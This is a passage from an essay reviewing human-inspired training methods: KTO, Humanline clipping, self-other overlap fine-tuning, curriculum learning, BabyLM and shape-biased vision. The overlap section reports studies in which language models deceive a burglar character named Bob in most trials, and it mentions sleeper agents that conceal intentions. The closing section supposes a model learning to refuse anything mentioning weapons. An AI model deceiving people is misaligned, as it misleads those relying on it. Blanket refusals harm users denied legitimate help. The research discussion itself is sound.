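| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, desirable examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable examples at three-quarters weight | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| KTO, desirable examples at double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 |

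The reference point contributes about four points on each test, but the shape of the curve matters more. The concave version flattens for gains, as KTO does, but keeps falling steeply for losses, as DPO's curve does. This change lowers KTO's scores almost to those of DPO, which suggests that most of KTO's advantage over DPO on these two tests comes from the flattening on the loss side. A straight line never levels off, so training can keep lowering the training loss by making undesirable answers less probable. This may be why the BBH score collapses with the straight-line version.

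Halving the weight of desirable examples makes undesirable ones count twice as much as desirable ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's ratio of 2.25. This loss-averse setting lowered the GSM8K score by 6.5 points and the BBH score by 22. Milder loss aversion, at three-quarters weight, lowered each score by only about two points. Doubling the weight of desirable examples also hurt performance, so these results suggest weighting the two kinds roughly equally rather than favouring gains. The effect also depends on the test, as the half-weight setting scored 32.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, slightly above the full method's 30.9.

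Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that loss aversion does poorly because success on most of these tests depends more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones. The way the loss weights labels may also contribute. Suppose 60% of raters call an answer desirable and 40% call it undesirable. With equal weights, approval outweighs disapproval by 0.6 to 0.4, and training makes the answer more probable. If desirable labels get half weight, disapproval outweighs approval by 0.4 to 0.3, and training makes the answer less probable even though most raters liked it. If undesirable labels get 2.25 times the weight of desirable ones, more than 69% of raters must approve of an answer for training to make it more probable.

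The researchers suggest, though it is not one of their results, that a heavier weight on undesirable examples (λ_U) may work better for tasks where avoiding the worst outcome matters most, such as preventing toxic language. This is plausible, and it shows how little the choice of weight depends on psychology. A developer would raise λ_U because toxic answers do a lot of damage, regardless of how people feel about losing $100.

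### Why the S shape helps

The KTO paper explains the S shape without referring to human choice. An example's influence on training is proportional to the slope of the curve, and the S curve is nearly flat at both ends. If an answer is labelled desirable but β(r − z₀) is −4, the model has moved strongly away from it. The slope there is about 0.018 on the S curve and 0.98 on the concave curve, so the same example has about 55 times as much influence under the concave curve. Examples that fit this badly are often mislabelled, and KTO mostly ignores them. The paper acknowledges the risk that KTO also ignores examples that are correct but hard to learn.

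*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also proves that when raters disagree, DPO can make the minority's preferred answer more probable if the reference model already favours it strongly enough. KTO's updates always move towards the majority's choice, provided that λ_D and λ_U are equal. This guarantee therefore applies to a version of the method without loss aversion.

The S shape came from prospect theory, but the two explanations of its success predict different results. If it works by discounting bad labels, its advantage should shrink as the labels get cleaner. If it works because it matches how people value text, the advantage should remain even with clean labels, and the best curve should be the one researchers measure in the raters. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO when the data contain little noise or contradiction, which supports the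 first explanation. The ablations also support it, because the labels in that dataset were synthetic and GSM8K's correct answers don't depend on how anyone feels about gains and losses.

The best evidence for the psychological reading comes from human judges. They preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. The researchers suggest that the gap is wider with human judges because KTO optimises something closer to what people value. But each human figure comes from only 214 comparisons and has a margin of error of more than five points either way, so chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

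They also make the broader claim that DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) work partly because they too reflect human biases. They define a class of "human-aware losses" and prove that both methods belong to it. Two methods from inside the class did better than two from outside it, though the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. But the definition requires only a reference point and a value that never falls as the outcome improves, so a method can belong to the class without loss aversion or an S-shaped value curve, the features that make prospect theory distinctive. The researchers acknowledge that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

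### Clipping as a distortion of probability

KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. People give too much weight to unlikely extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. For a probability a of doing at least as well as some outcome, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a perceived probability of

Ω(a) = a^γ ÷ (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, people see probabilities as they are, but for most people it lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.61, a 1% chance feels like about 5.5% and a 90% chance like about 71%.

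Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use this half of the theory to explain why online training usually gives better results than offline training, though it takes much longer. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers, which a reward model or a program then scores. In offline training, it learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models. Liu and colleagues argue that a model serves people best if it trains on answers in the proportions in which people *think* it produces them. Fresh answers from the model come closer to those proportions than older answers from other sources.

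Liu and colleagues extend the argument to clipping, which is used in PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both algorithms compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability under a slightly earlier version. Clipping limits the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token's probability has already risen from 10% to 12%, the clipped part of the formula does not reward raising it further. The inventors of PPO added clipping to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that it is also a special case of a procedure they designed to imitate human perception. The procedure rejects a token when its ratio falls below a random threshold.

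The proof shows only that clipping and the human distortion belong to the same large family, and they are very different members of it. The procedure draws its threshold from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. For the human distortion, the first parameter is γ, which is at most 1, and the second is exactly 1. To arrive at clipping, the proof lets both parameters grow without limit, and in that limit the threshold is no longer random.

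However, the theory did lead to a new method, which is more than most comparisons with people achieve. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if online training works because it resembles human perception, they could adjust offline training to do the same. Their "humanline" version of a method makes two changes. Syncing regularly updates the reference model to the trained model's state one step earlier. Clipping then limits every token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with three methods and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length:

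| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

The humanline version closed the gap in all three cases, and for GRPO it ran more than six times as fast as online training. However, it needs suitable data. A larger model, Gemma2-27B, reached 67.5% with one set of answers, about the same as with online training, but only 56.3% with a weaker set.

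### Does Humanline's success confirm the psychology?

The theory deserves less credit for its prediction if the result was likely anyway. Clipping had stabilised training before, and other researchers had already tried repeated and asymmetric clipping. An engineer who didn't know the theory might therefore have expected both changes to help.

The ablation supports the same conclusion. Syncing accounts for most of the improvement, and without it the method does no better than ordinary offline training. Liu and colleagues justify syncing on the grounds that the standard for judging a model should move as the model improves. This argument concerns the reference point, not distorted probabilities. Clipping, the part they derive from the distortion, is still necessary to match online training, but the exact limits hardly matter. The final method doesn't use the human constant γ, and random thresholds,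 which are closer to their theory, worked no better than plain clipping.

The details of the syncing matter. An earlier method updates the reference model just after a training step instead of just before it. Liu and colleagues ran it with an update every 1,024 steps, the interval that worked best for it, and it performed much worse than humanline syncing. But the two methods differ in both the timing and the frequency of their updates, and human perception doesn't obviously explain why either should make such a difference.

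Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics problems, where a program rewarded correct answers. Humanline GRPO reached the same accuracy as the online version, 59.3%, while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The result is useful for engineers but awkward for the theory, because human perception doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. The researchers suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the model reasons in language, "a human abstraction". A simpler explanation is that the two changes stabilise training on old data, whatever the task.

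The argument also assumes that people misperceive the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way as they misperceive those of gambles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that measuring perception over so many possible answers is intractable. Researchers could more easily run a partial test, using the version with random thresholds at several values of γ and asking people to judge the answers. The theory would gain support if values of γ typical of people did best, and if they lost that advantage when a program judged the answers instead.

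### Overlap between self and other

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio (2024) draw instead on research on empathy. When people watch someone else in pain, some of the same brain regions become active as when they are in pain themselves. Carauleanu and colleagues reason that deceiving someone requires a mind to treat itself and the other person differently, so they train models to process statements about themselves and about others in similar ways, hoping to make the models more honest.

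The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal, and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The network processes each prompt separately, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at one chosen layer. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets:

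loss = average of (activation for self − activation for other)²

If three activations were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, the loss would be (0.04 + 0 + 0.16) ÷ 3, or about 0.07. The formula has no term for honesty, and the training data contain no correct answers.

The test puts the model in a house with Bob, who is a burglar. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is where. The model wants to steal the expensive object, and so does Bob, who asks where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues count an answer as deceptive if it sends Bob to the cheap object. They tested three models, with 250 versions of the scenario for each of five training runs. They also measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of questions scored out of 10:

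| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.2% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.3% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

The abstract of a workshop version, also called *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral-7B. The starting rate evidently depends a good deal on the details of the test, but the fall is large in both versions.

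The two larger models also deceived far less often in scenarios that the training didn't cover. In a treasure hunt where the model could mislead Bob, their rate of deception fell from about 100% to zero, while Mistral-7B's stayed close to 100%. In a scenario about escaping from a locked room, the rate fell to 59% for Mistral-7B, 7% for Gemma and under 1% for CalmeRys. These scenarios still resemble the original, with a character named Bob and something valuable whose location the model can reveal or hide.

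### Simpler explanations of the fall in deception

Carauleanu and colleagues compared their fine-tuning method with prompting the model to be honest to Bob. The prompt had almost no effect, so the fine-tuning did something the prompt did not. But the comparison can't show that targeting overlap was the reason, because the prompted model received no fine-tuning at all.

A thief who recommends a room to himself names the one with the object he wants. If training makes the model treat the prompt about Bob the same way, the model may simply learn to name the room with the desired object, whoever is asking. That habit alone would produce honest answers in the burglar scenario, and probably in the treasure hunt too, without any general change in how the model represents other people. Ordinary fine-tuning to give the same answer to both prompts might teach the same habit.

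The main results do not include a model fine-tuned in that ordinary way, which would be the most informative matched baseline. A second baseline could apply the overlap loss to pairs of prompts about two strangers, such as Bob and Alice. If either baseline reduced deception as much as the original method, the reduction would not depend on the overlap between self and other.

The researchers measured whether overlap increased throughout the network, and the evidence is mixed. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The difference between self and other in the MLP layers fell by 27% in Mistral-7B and 47% in CalmeRys. It did not change in Gemma, although Gemma's rate of deception fell by more than 90 percentage points. The researchers looked at Gemma's attention layers only after finding no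 change in its MLP layers, and found a fall of about 30%. The loss acts directly on the output of an attention layer, so a change there is less surprising.

Changes in activations are also hard to interpret without a control. Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models trained on correct and incorrect answers, and reports that LoRA substantially changes activations whatever the training data contain. LoRA itself could therefore have caused some of the changes in the overlap experiments.

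A second experiment used two simple agents that move around a plane. Only the blue agent is told which of two landmarks is the goal, and the red agent follows the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the false landmark. They then added an overlap loss, which compared the blue agent's activations when the red agent was out of sight and when it was in view. The blue agent became much less deceptive, even though the researchers still rewarded it for deception. Average overlap also distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones, with perfect accuracy when the researchers averaged over enough episodes.

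Here the loss trains the blue agent to react the same way whether or not the red agent is there. An agent that ignores its rival can't lure it anywhere, and heads straight for the goal. The honest agents also had no reason to respond to the red one, which would explain why their overlap was high. The loss includes a term that keeps the agent's movements close to its earlier ones, which limits how much it can ignore, but indifference to the other agent still explains the result at least as well as anything like empathy.

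### What brain scans show about empathy

Carauleanu and colleagues cite neuroscientific theories that empathy depends on overlap between the brain's responses to one's own experiences and to other people's. They add that unusually altruistic people show more overlap and people with psychopathic traits show less, and that altruists lie less when a lie would harm someone. From this, they suggest that overlap may influence how inclined people are to deceive.

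One of the studies they cite, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, compared people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with people who had not. Participants lay in a brain scanner while they expected and felt pain, and while they watched a stranger do the same. The donors' responses to their own fear and to the stranger's fear were more alike than those of the other participants. For pain, the donors showed this greater similarity only when they watched without instructions. After a prompt to empathise, the two groups did not differ. The study supports a link between this overlap in responses and self-sacrificing altruism, especially where fear is involved. However, it compared existing groups of people, so it did not test whether increasing the overlap changes behaviour, and it did not measure lying.

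Neuroscientists disagree about whether felt and observed pain share a representation. A scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so two separate groups of neurons in the same region can look like one. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that overlapping activity does not establish a shared representation, since both experiences also involve general processes such as arousal. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) examined detailed patterns of activity instead of whole regions and found that felt and observed pain produced distinguishable patterns.

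According to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, the consensus for many years was that physical pain and empathy for pain are intimately connected, but this view has recently met significant challenges. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, call the question "unresolved". The claim that people have shared responses to their own and others' pain is therefore weaker than when it became popular. The fall in deceptive answers doesn't depend on this claim, because a loss that makes two sets of activations alike works the same way whatever the brain does. But without the claim, there is less reason to expect the effect to extend beyond the burglar and treasure-hunt scenarios to the rest of a model's behaviour.

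### Can overlap survive, and would it help?

Critics of the method object that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from its user. When someone asks for coffee, the AI system should bring that person a coffee and not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related distinction by telling each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asking where Bob thought the object was. Mistral-7B and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time, down from 100%. The models had not confused their own knowledge with Bob's, but the test doesn't measure whether they can tell whose wishes they should serve.

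Another objection is that learning will undo the overlap. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 when it is about to eat a cookie and, because of overlap, a reward of 2 when Joe is about to eat one. Joe eats his cookie and the agent receives nothing. Each time this happens, ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowers the reward the agent expects from Joe's cookie, until the agent no longer cares whether Joe eats. People don't seem to lose their empathy this way, so the critic who gave this example concluded that the brain must have some mechanism that protects it. A defender of overlap training agreed that such mechanisms probably exist and suggested tolerance for risk as one possibility, but couldn't say definitely how it would work. If the critic is right, overlap training copies the overlap but leaves out the mechanism that preserves it in people.

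Defenders answer that the alternatives are worse, because training that rewards only outward behaviour may teach a capable system to hide its aims, whereas overlap training acts on internal processing. Critics doubt that this makes the effect more lasting, since a system able to reflect on itself would know that it is not Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple, and that a model might deceive itself or become inconsistent only on the kinds of prompt used in training. They propose to try the method on sleeper agents, models that researchers have deliberately trained to conceal their intentions over long periods. Learning to name the room with the valuable object would not help a model pass that test.

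## Learning in the order that children do

KTO and overlap training draw on research about adults. Other methods draw on childhood, usually by borrowing an order, with simple material before complex or weak abilities before strong ones. Machine learning researchers call a fixed order of training examples, usually from easy to hard, a curriculum. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) introduces the idea under the heading "Human Learning is Curriculum Learning" and points out that children learn easy concepts first. This analogy is easier to test than most, because a researcher can shuffle the same examples and train the network again.

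### Elman's small network

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can hold less in mind, an idea she called "less is more". A child who retains only fragments of what he hears has few pieces to compare and soon notices which ones recur. An adult remembers whole phrases and has many more analyses to sort through. Newport had found that deaf adults who met American Sign Language in infancy used its grammar more consistently than those who met it in their teens, even after decades of signing. This is good evidence that age matters, but weaker evidence that memory is the reason, since children differ from adults in many other ways.

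Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested a similar idea on a small network. He invented an English-like language of about two dozen words, with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network took in one word at a time and predicted the next. Its memory was a copy of its own internal state, which it received as extra input after each word. To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to keep track of the plural "boys" through the clause "who chase dogs".

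When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed, even on the training sentences. It sometimes matched a main verb to a distant subject and then made an error in an easier case, such as "girl chase". The failure recurred with several starting conditions and network designs.

He then divided the training into five phases, each with five passes through 10,000 new sentences. The first phase contained only simple sentences. The share with relative clauses then rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well.

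Elman pointed out that children don't learn this way. Adults simplify their speech to some extent, but children hear every kind of sentence from the beginning, while their memory and attention span grow. In a second experiment he therefore used the full language throughout and restricted the network's memory instead. In the first phase he wiped the memory after every three or four words, then after every four or five, and so on, until in the last phase he didn't wipe it at all. The first phase needed 12 passes instead of five, but the final result was as good as before.

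He explained both successes the same way. Simple sentences, or short fragments of complicated ones, contain only a few regularities, such as the difference between nouns and verbs or singular and plural. A network that learns these first builds its later learning on them, while one that is exposed to everything at once gets stuck on a partial solution that works fairly often.

This explanation also predicts that starting small will do harm when the easy cases lead the network to the wrong general rule. Elman's example is "exclusive or", a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If the researcher withholds the case in which both inputs are true, the network learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three cases, and it can't adjust when the fourth case arrives.

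### Why others could not reproduce the benefit

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) tried to reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences, using a grammar nearly identical to Elman's. They added restrictions based on meaning. For example, people and animals can walk, but only people can walk something else, and it has to be a dog. In some versions of the language, these restrictions also linked a noun to its relative clause, as they do in English. In others they didn't, and one version, like Elman's, had no restrictions based on meaning.

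The study compared two timetables of 26 passes each. One began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages, and the other used a mixture with 75% complex sentences throughout. The comparison used the best 16 of 20 runs of each timetable on each of six versions of the language. Starting with the full mixture gave better results overall, and starting with simple sentences was not better on any version. The advantage of the full mixture grew as the links between nouns and clauses became more consistent, and so more like English.

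Rohde and Plaut then went looking for a language in which starting small would help. These are the average errors, measured against the best possible predictions (lower is better):

| Language | Simple first | Full language throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Clause unrelated to its noun, 75% complex sentences | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Clause agrees in number only, all complex | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| Clause fully linked in meaning, all complex | 0.120 | 0.112 |
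| Clause unrelated to its noun, all complex | 0.064 | 0.105 |

The benefit was significant only for the last language. Every sentence in that language has a relative clause that contains no information about the noun it describes, not even whether the noun is singular, so the network has to remember the noun through a stretch of irrelevant words. Human languages rarely require this, since the words in between usually give some hint of what comes later.

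Much of the disagreement with Elman seems to come from technical settings. His network started with parameters within 0.001 of zero, while Rohde and Plaut's ranged from −1 to 1, and the two also used different step sizes and error measures. When Rohde and Plaut adopted settings close to his, training on the full language still gave better results, but the squared error was roughly 20 times as high as with their own settings. Elman's network may therefore have been learning badly for reasons other than the order of training. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut also suggested that earlier studies stopped training on complex sentences too early.

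The longer study by Rohde and Plaut (1999), *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, extends the conclusion from simplified input to limited memory. Neither was necessary for learning, and both hindered it as the language became more like English. Rohde and Plaut argue that these networks already learn short-range patterns first and build up to longer ones, so a simplified start adds nothing and can leave the network with habits it later has to unlearn.

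Newport could still be right about children, whose brains may need a restriction that these networks don't. But Elman described his argument about children as indirect, because it rested on what networks do. Without a robust gain in the networks, his simulations no longer give much support to the claim about children.

Starting small does help in some other tasks. *On learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (2018) trained a later type of recurrent network on the meanings of expressions in a toy language. The network's accuracy reached 100% when longer expressions were introduced gradually, but never passed 26% when all lengths were present from the start. Learning suffered if complexity rose too fast or too slowly.

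Researchers have also returned to memory limits. According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), transformers learn language better when their memory of earlier words fades, but they become worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. The limit therefore made them less like people, at least on that measure. It also differs from Elman's limit, in which memory began small and grew.

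### Easy, hard and random orders

Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave the idea its current name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They started from the observation that people and animals learn much better when examples come in a meaningful order. In one experiment, a network learned to classify drawings of regular shapes, such as circles and squares, and then ellipses and rectangles. It made fewer errors than a network that saw only the harder set. The first network had also seen more kinds of drawing, so Bengio and colleagues trained a third network on both sets mixed together. The first still did better.

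In their other experiment, a language model trained at first only on passages made up of the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary then grew in steps. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* reports that the randomly ordered baseline did better early on, and that the curriculum overtook it only after enough training. Rohde and Plaut suspected the opposite bias in earlier work, that short training runs made the curriculum look better than it was. Which ordering does better can apparently depend on how long training lasts.

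Bengio and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason for the gain, one that doesn't depend on how children learn in school. Easy examples may give the network a smoother version of the problem, with fewer poor solutions to get stuck in, and training can then move gradually to the full problem.

A curriculum changes the size of the pool of examples over time, as well as their order. A network that begins with the easiest tenth of the examples trains on that small set many times before moving to a larger one. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur separated these two effects in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021). They trained image classifiers on thousands of schedules in which the pool grew over time, with examples added from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order.

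On standard image tests, the curricula brought only marginal benefits, and the random order did as well as the other two or better. Any benefit therefore came from the growing pool of examples, not from their difficulty. Crediting difficulty is like crediting bedtime revision for a gain that comes from repetition, and exposing either mistake requires the same kind of baseline.

Wu and colleagues also found that networks trained without a curriculum learn the examples in a highly consistent order, which agrees with Rohde and Plaut's account of recurrent networks. If a network already learns examples in order of difficulty, arranging the training data that way adds little.

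Easy-first order did help when training time was short and when many labels were wrong, while hard-first order helped in neither case. The benefit with wrong labels probably arises because mislabelled pictures look difficult, so an easy-first order postpones them. The benefit with short training is more promising for the comparison with childhood, since a child has limited time and hears most sentences only once. This is a reason to test curricula on amounts of data closer to a child's.

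### Language models on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits teams in its main tracks to 10 million or 100 million words of text. Ordinary language models get far more. According to BabyLM's website, the 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word that a 13-year-old has heard.

Many teams have tried curricula, sorting the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or depth of grammatical structure. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) conclude in their review, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, that such hand-made orders have not consistently improved results. In the 2025 round, which drew 32 models, curricula were again the most popular approach. But the best results came from changes to the training objective or the network's design, as Charpentier, Choshen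 and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*.

Orders that depend on the model have done better. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) assumes that children proceed from easy to complex language, but it sorts the text by a score taken from the model's training. Bazin and colleagues report that such strategies substantially affect learning, though they may lack biological or psychological plausibility. A parent, for example, could not calculate how much a sentence will influence a child's later predictions. The comparison with children suggested using a curriculum, but the improvement came from ordering the text by measurements of the network.

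The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track departed further from the order in which children learn. During training, the model fills in hidden words, and the hidden words are increasingly ones it predicts poorly. Bazin and colleagues regard this as a kind of model-driven curriculum, but it focuses training on hard words instead of leaving them for later.

That round also measured how closely models resembled people, for example by comparing their predictions with human reading times and with the ages at which children learn words. The same winner scored 58.3 on language tasks but only 8.4 on human likeness, while a plain GPT-2 baseline scored 49.1 and 19.8. A contest that rewards learning well from little text won't necessarily produce models that learn as children do.

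GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner and a baseline in 2025, uses something like Elman's growing memory. Its training passages are 128 tokens long for the first 60% of training, then 256, then 512. Its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks in the 100-million-word track, ahead of the best new entry at 58.4. Short passages also take less compute to process, so an engineer could adopt this schedule for efficiency alone. Charpentier and colleagues do not isolate the schedule's effect, so it is unclear how much it contributes to the score.

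The claim about children is itself in doubt. Bazin and colleagues cite research in which the grammar that children hear grows more complex with age. But *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* examined CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children, and found no strong differences in syntax between age groups, which is closer to Elman's view that children hear the full language from the start. Some of the curricula it tried helped with reading tasks, but the main improvement came from discarding sentences that the researchers couldn't classify grammatically. Cleaning the data therefore helped more than ordering it developmentally.

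The way adults talk to children may matter more than the order in which they say things. An earlier study found that models trained on speech to children could outperform models trained on the same amount of text for adults. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in English, French and German, using Wikipedia as the text for adults. Across two training objectives and three grammar tests, speech to children gave no consistent advantage.

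In 2025 the organisers also ran a separate track that let a model learn from a larger model's feedback, which they justified by the role of interaction in human language learning. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in that track outperformed the models in the ordinary 100-million-word track.

*The BabyLM Challenge*, a participant's article in The Transmitter, is more favourable. It concludes from the first two rounds that some inspiration from human language acquisition can improve learning. This is compatible with the poor record of hand-made curricula, which are only one of many ideas that human language acquisition can inspire.

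BabyLM tests developmental order imperfectly. Competitors may go through their text ten times, while a child hears a conversation once. Much of the text is subtitles, books and encyclopedia articles, and the models have no body, surroundings or conversation partners. A curriculum might help a learner that has these. But the contest shows that sorting text by difficulty does not reliably help the models that developers actually train, even when data are scarce.

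The 2026 round keeps the limit of ten passes and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) tests the effect of order by training models on text that mixes languages, either shuffled or in three stages that end with unmixed text, and doing the same with a corpus that contains no mixing. Each combination is run eight times, so the design can separate the effect of order from the effect of the mixed text and from luck. However, the staged models restart their learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each parameter update) at every stage, so a fair baseline would have to restart it too.

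In a related contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a compact model trained with a curriculum was among the most successful entries from 18 teams. Its high rank alone doesn't show that the curriculum helped, since the leading models also differed in design.

### Shape and texture

A better-documented fact about children, this one involving vision, is that they tend to apply a new noun to objects of the same shape. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. The children tended to choose by shape, even when the size or material differed. This preference is useful for learning words because many everyday nouns refer to things with similar shapes. In 2002 Smith and colleagues taught a small group of 17-month-olds names for objects grouped by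 shape. Over the following weeks, these toddlers learned new nouns outside the laboratory faster than a comparison group.

Image classifiers often do the reverse, relying on texture more than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard network, ResNet-50, about 22%. The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the outlines but scrambled the texture so that it no longer helped the network to name the object. After this training, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time.

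Networks trained this way also coped better with many kinds of distortion, including noise and changes of contrast. The paper presents this robustness as a benefit of relying on shape. Blur was an exception, which is awkward for that explanation. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves the general outline, so a network that recognises objects by outline should do especially well on blurred pictures.

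Repainting changes the balance between shape and texture, but it also gives the network far more varied images, and variety alone often makes networks more robust. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained networks on different combinations of natural photographs, repainted ones and images that emphasise edges. Edge images encourage reliance on shape without adding the variety of painted styles.

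Mummadi and colleagues found no clear correlation between how much a network relied on shape and how robust it was, though there should have been one if shape were responsible. They found that repainted images were essential for high robustness, and concluded that the variety of styles produced the gain and that greater reliance on shape was only a by-product.

Children prefer shape when they extend names to new objects, and training on repainted images makes networks more robust, but the evidence is against the first fact explaining the second. The mismatch was visible from the beginning, because the research on toddlers concerns which objects share a name, while the networks are tested on whether they still recognise a dog under noise. A child could be good at naming objects by shape without being good at recognising them under noise.

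### A developmental diet of images

Newborns have blurred vision, miss faint contrasts, and have a weak sense of colour. All three improve with age, at different rates. A 2018 paper by Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that the early blur is useful because it forces the visual system to combine information over large areas. They pointed to children who had cataracts removed years after birth. These children began to see with sharper vision than a newborn's, and they have lasting difficulty with faces. The proposal is plausible, but years without normal sight could also have harmed these children in other ways.

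In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Zejin Lu and colleagues (2025) used decades of measurements of human eyesight to estimate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity change from early infancy to adulthood. They then filtered a network's training images to match, starting with images as a newborn might see them and ending with images as an adult does.

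The resulting networks relied on shape more than any others the researchers could find in earlier reports. They were better than conventionally trained networks at recognising abstract shapes against complex backgrounds and at resisting both ordinary distortions and adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network). They also outperformed much larger models trained on far more images.

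Lu and colleagues varied the three components separately, and their ablations suggest that contrast sensitivity matters most. Blur, which earlier researchers had emphasised, mattered less. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of infant vision, in which poor focus teaches the brain to see whole objects. Testing the components separately also revealed more about the developmental regime than a single score would have. Contrast sensitivity probably matters most because much fine texture consists of faint contrasts. A filter that removes them leaves strong edges, so the network has to learn from outlines.

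That reason would apply to any filter with the same effect, whether or not it followed a child's development. Removing one component shows that it contributes, but not that the network needs it to change on a human timetable. To test the timetable, researchers would give a second network the same filtered images in random order, and a third the same images from clearest to poorest. If the shuffled network did as well as the first, the gain would come from variety in the images, as Mummadi and colleagues found for painted styles. If only the infant-to-adult order worked, the comparison with child development would have much better support than any hand-made curriculum for language has.

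### Developmental stages in alignment

These experiments measure grammar, image recognition and resistance to distortion. Resistance to distortion matters for safety, because a car's camera system has to recognise a pedestrian in fog. But a network that can do this may still have been trained to pursue the wrong goal, and better grammar doesn't make a model honest. The results therefore give little direct support to proposals to align a model in stages resembling childhood, such as teaching clear moral rules first and difficult dilemmas later.

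Elman's networks show how starting with easy cases could go wrong. A network that sees only the easy cases of "exclusive or" learns a simpler rule and can't unlearn it. A model that begins with plainly harmful requests might similarly learn to refuse anything that mentions a weapon, and later examples about museum exhibits or crime novels might not fully correct this. Modern training is better at revising early lessons than Elman's networks were, so this is a possibility to test and not a prediction. But people who compare alignment to bringing up a child often want early lessons to last, and a mistaken lesson could last for the same reason as a good one.

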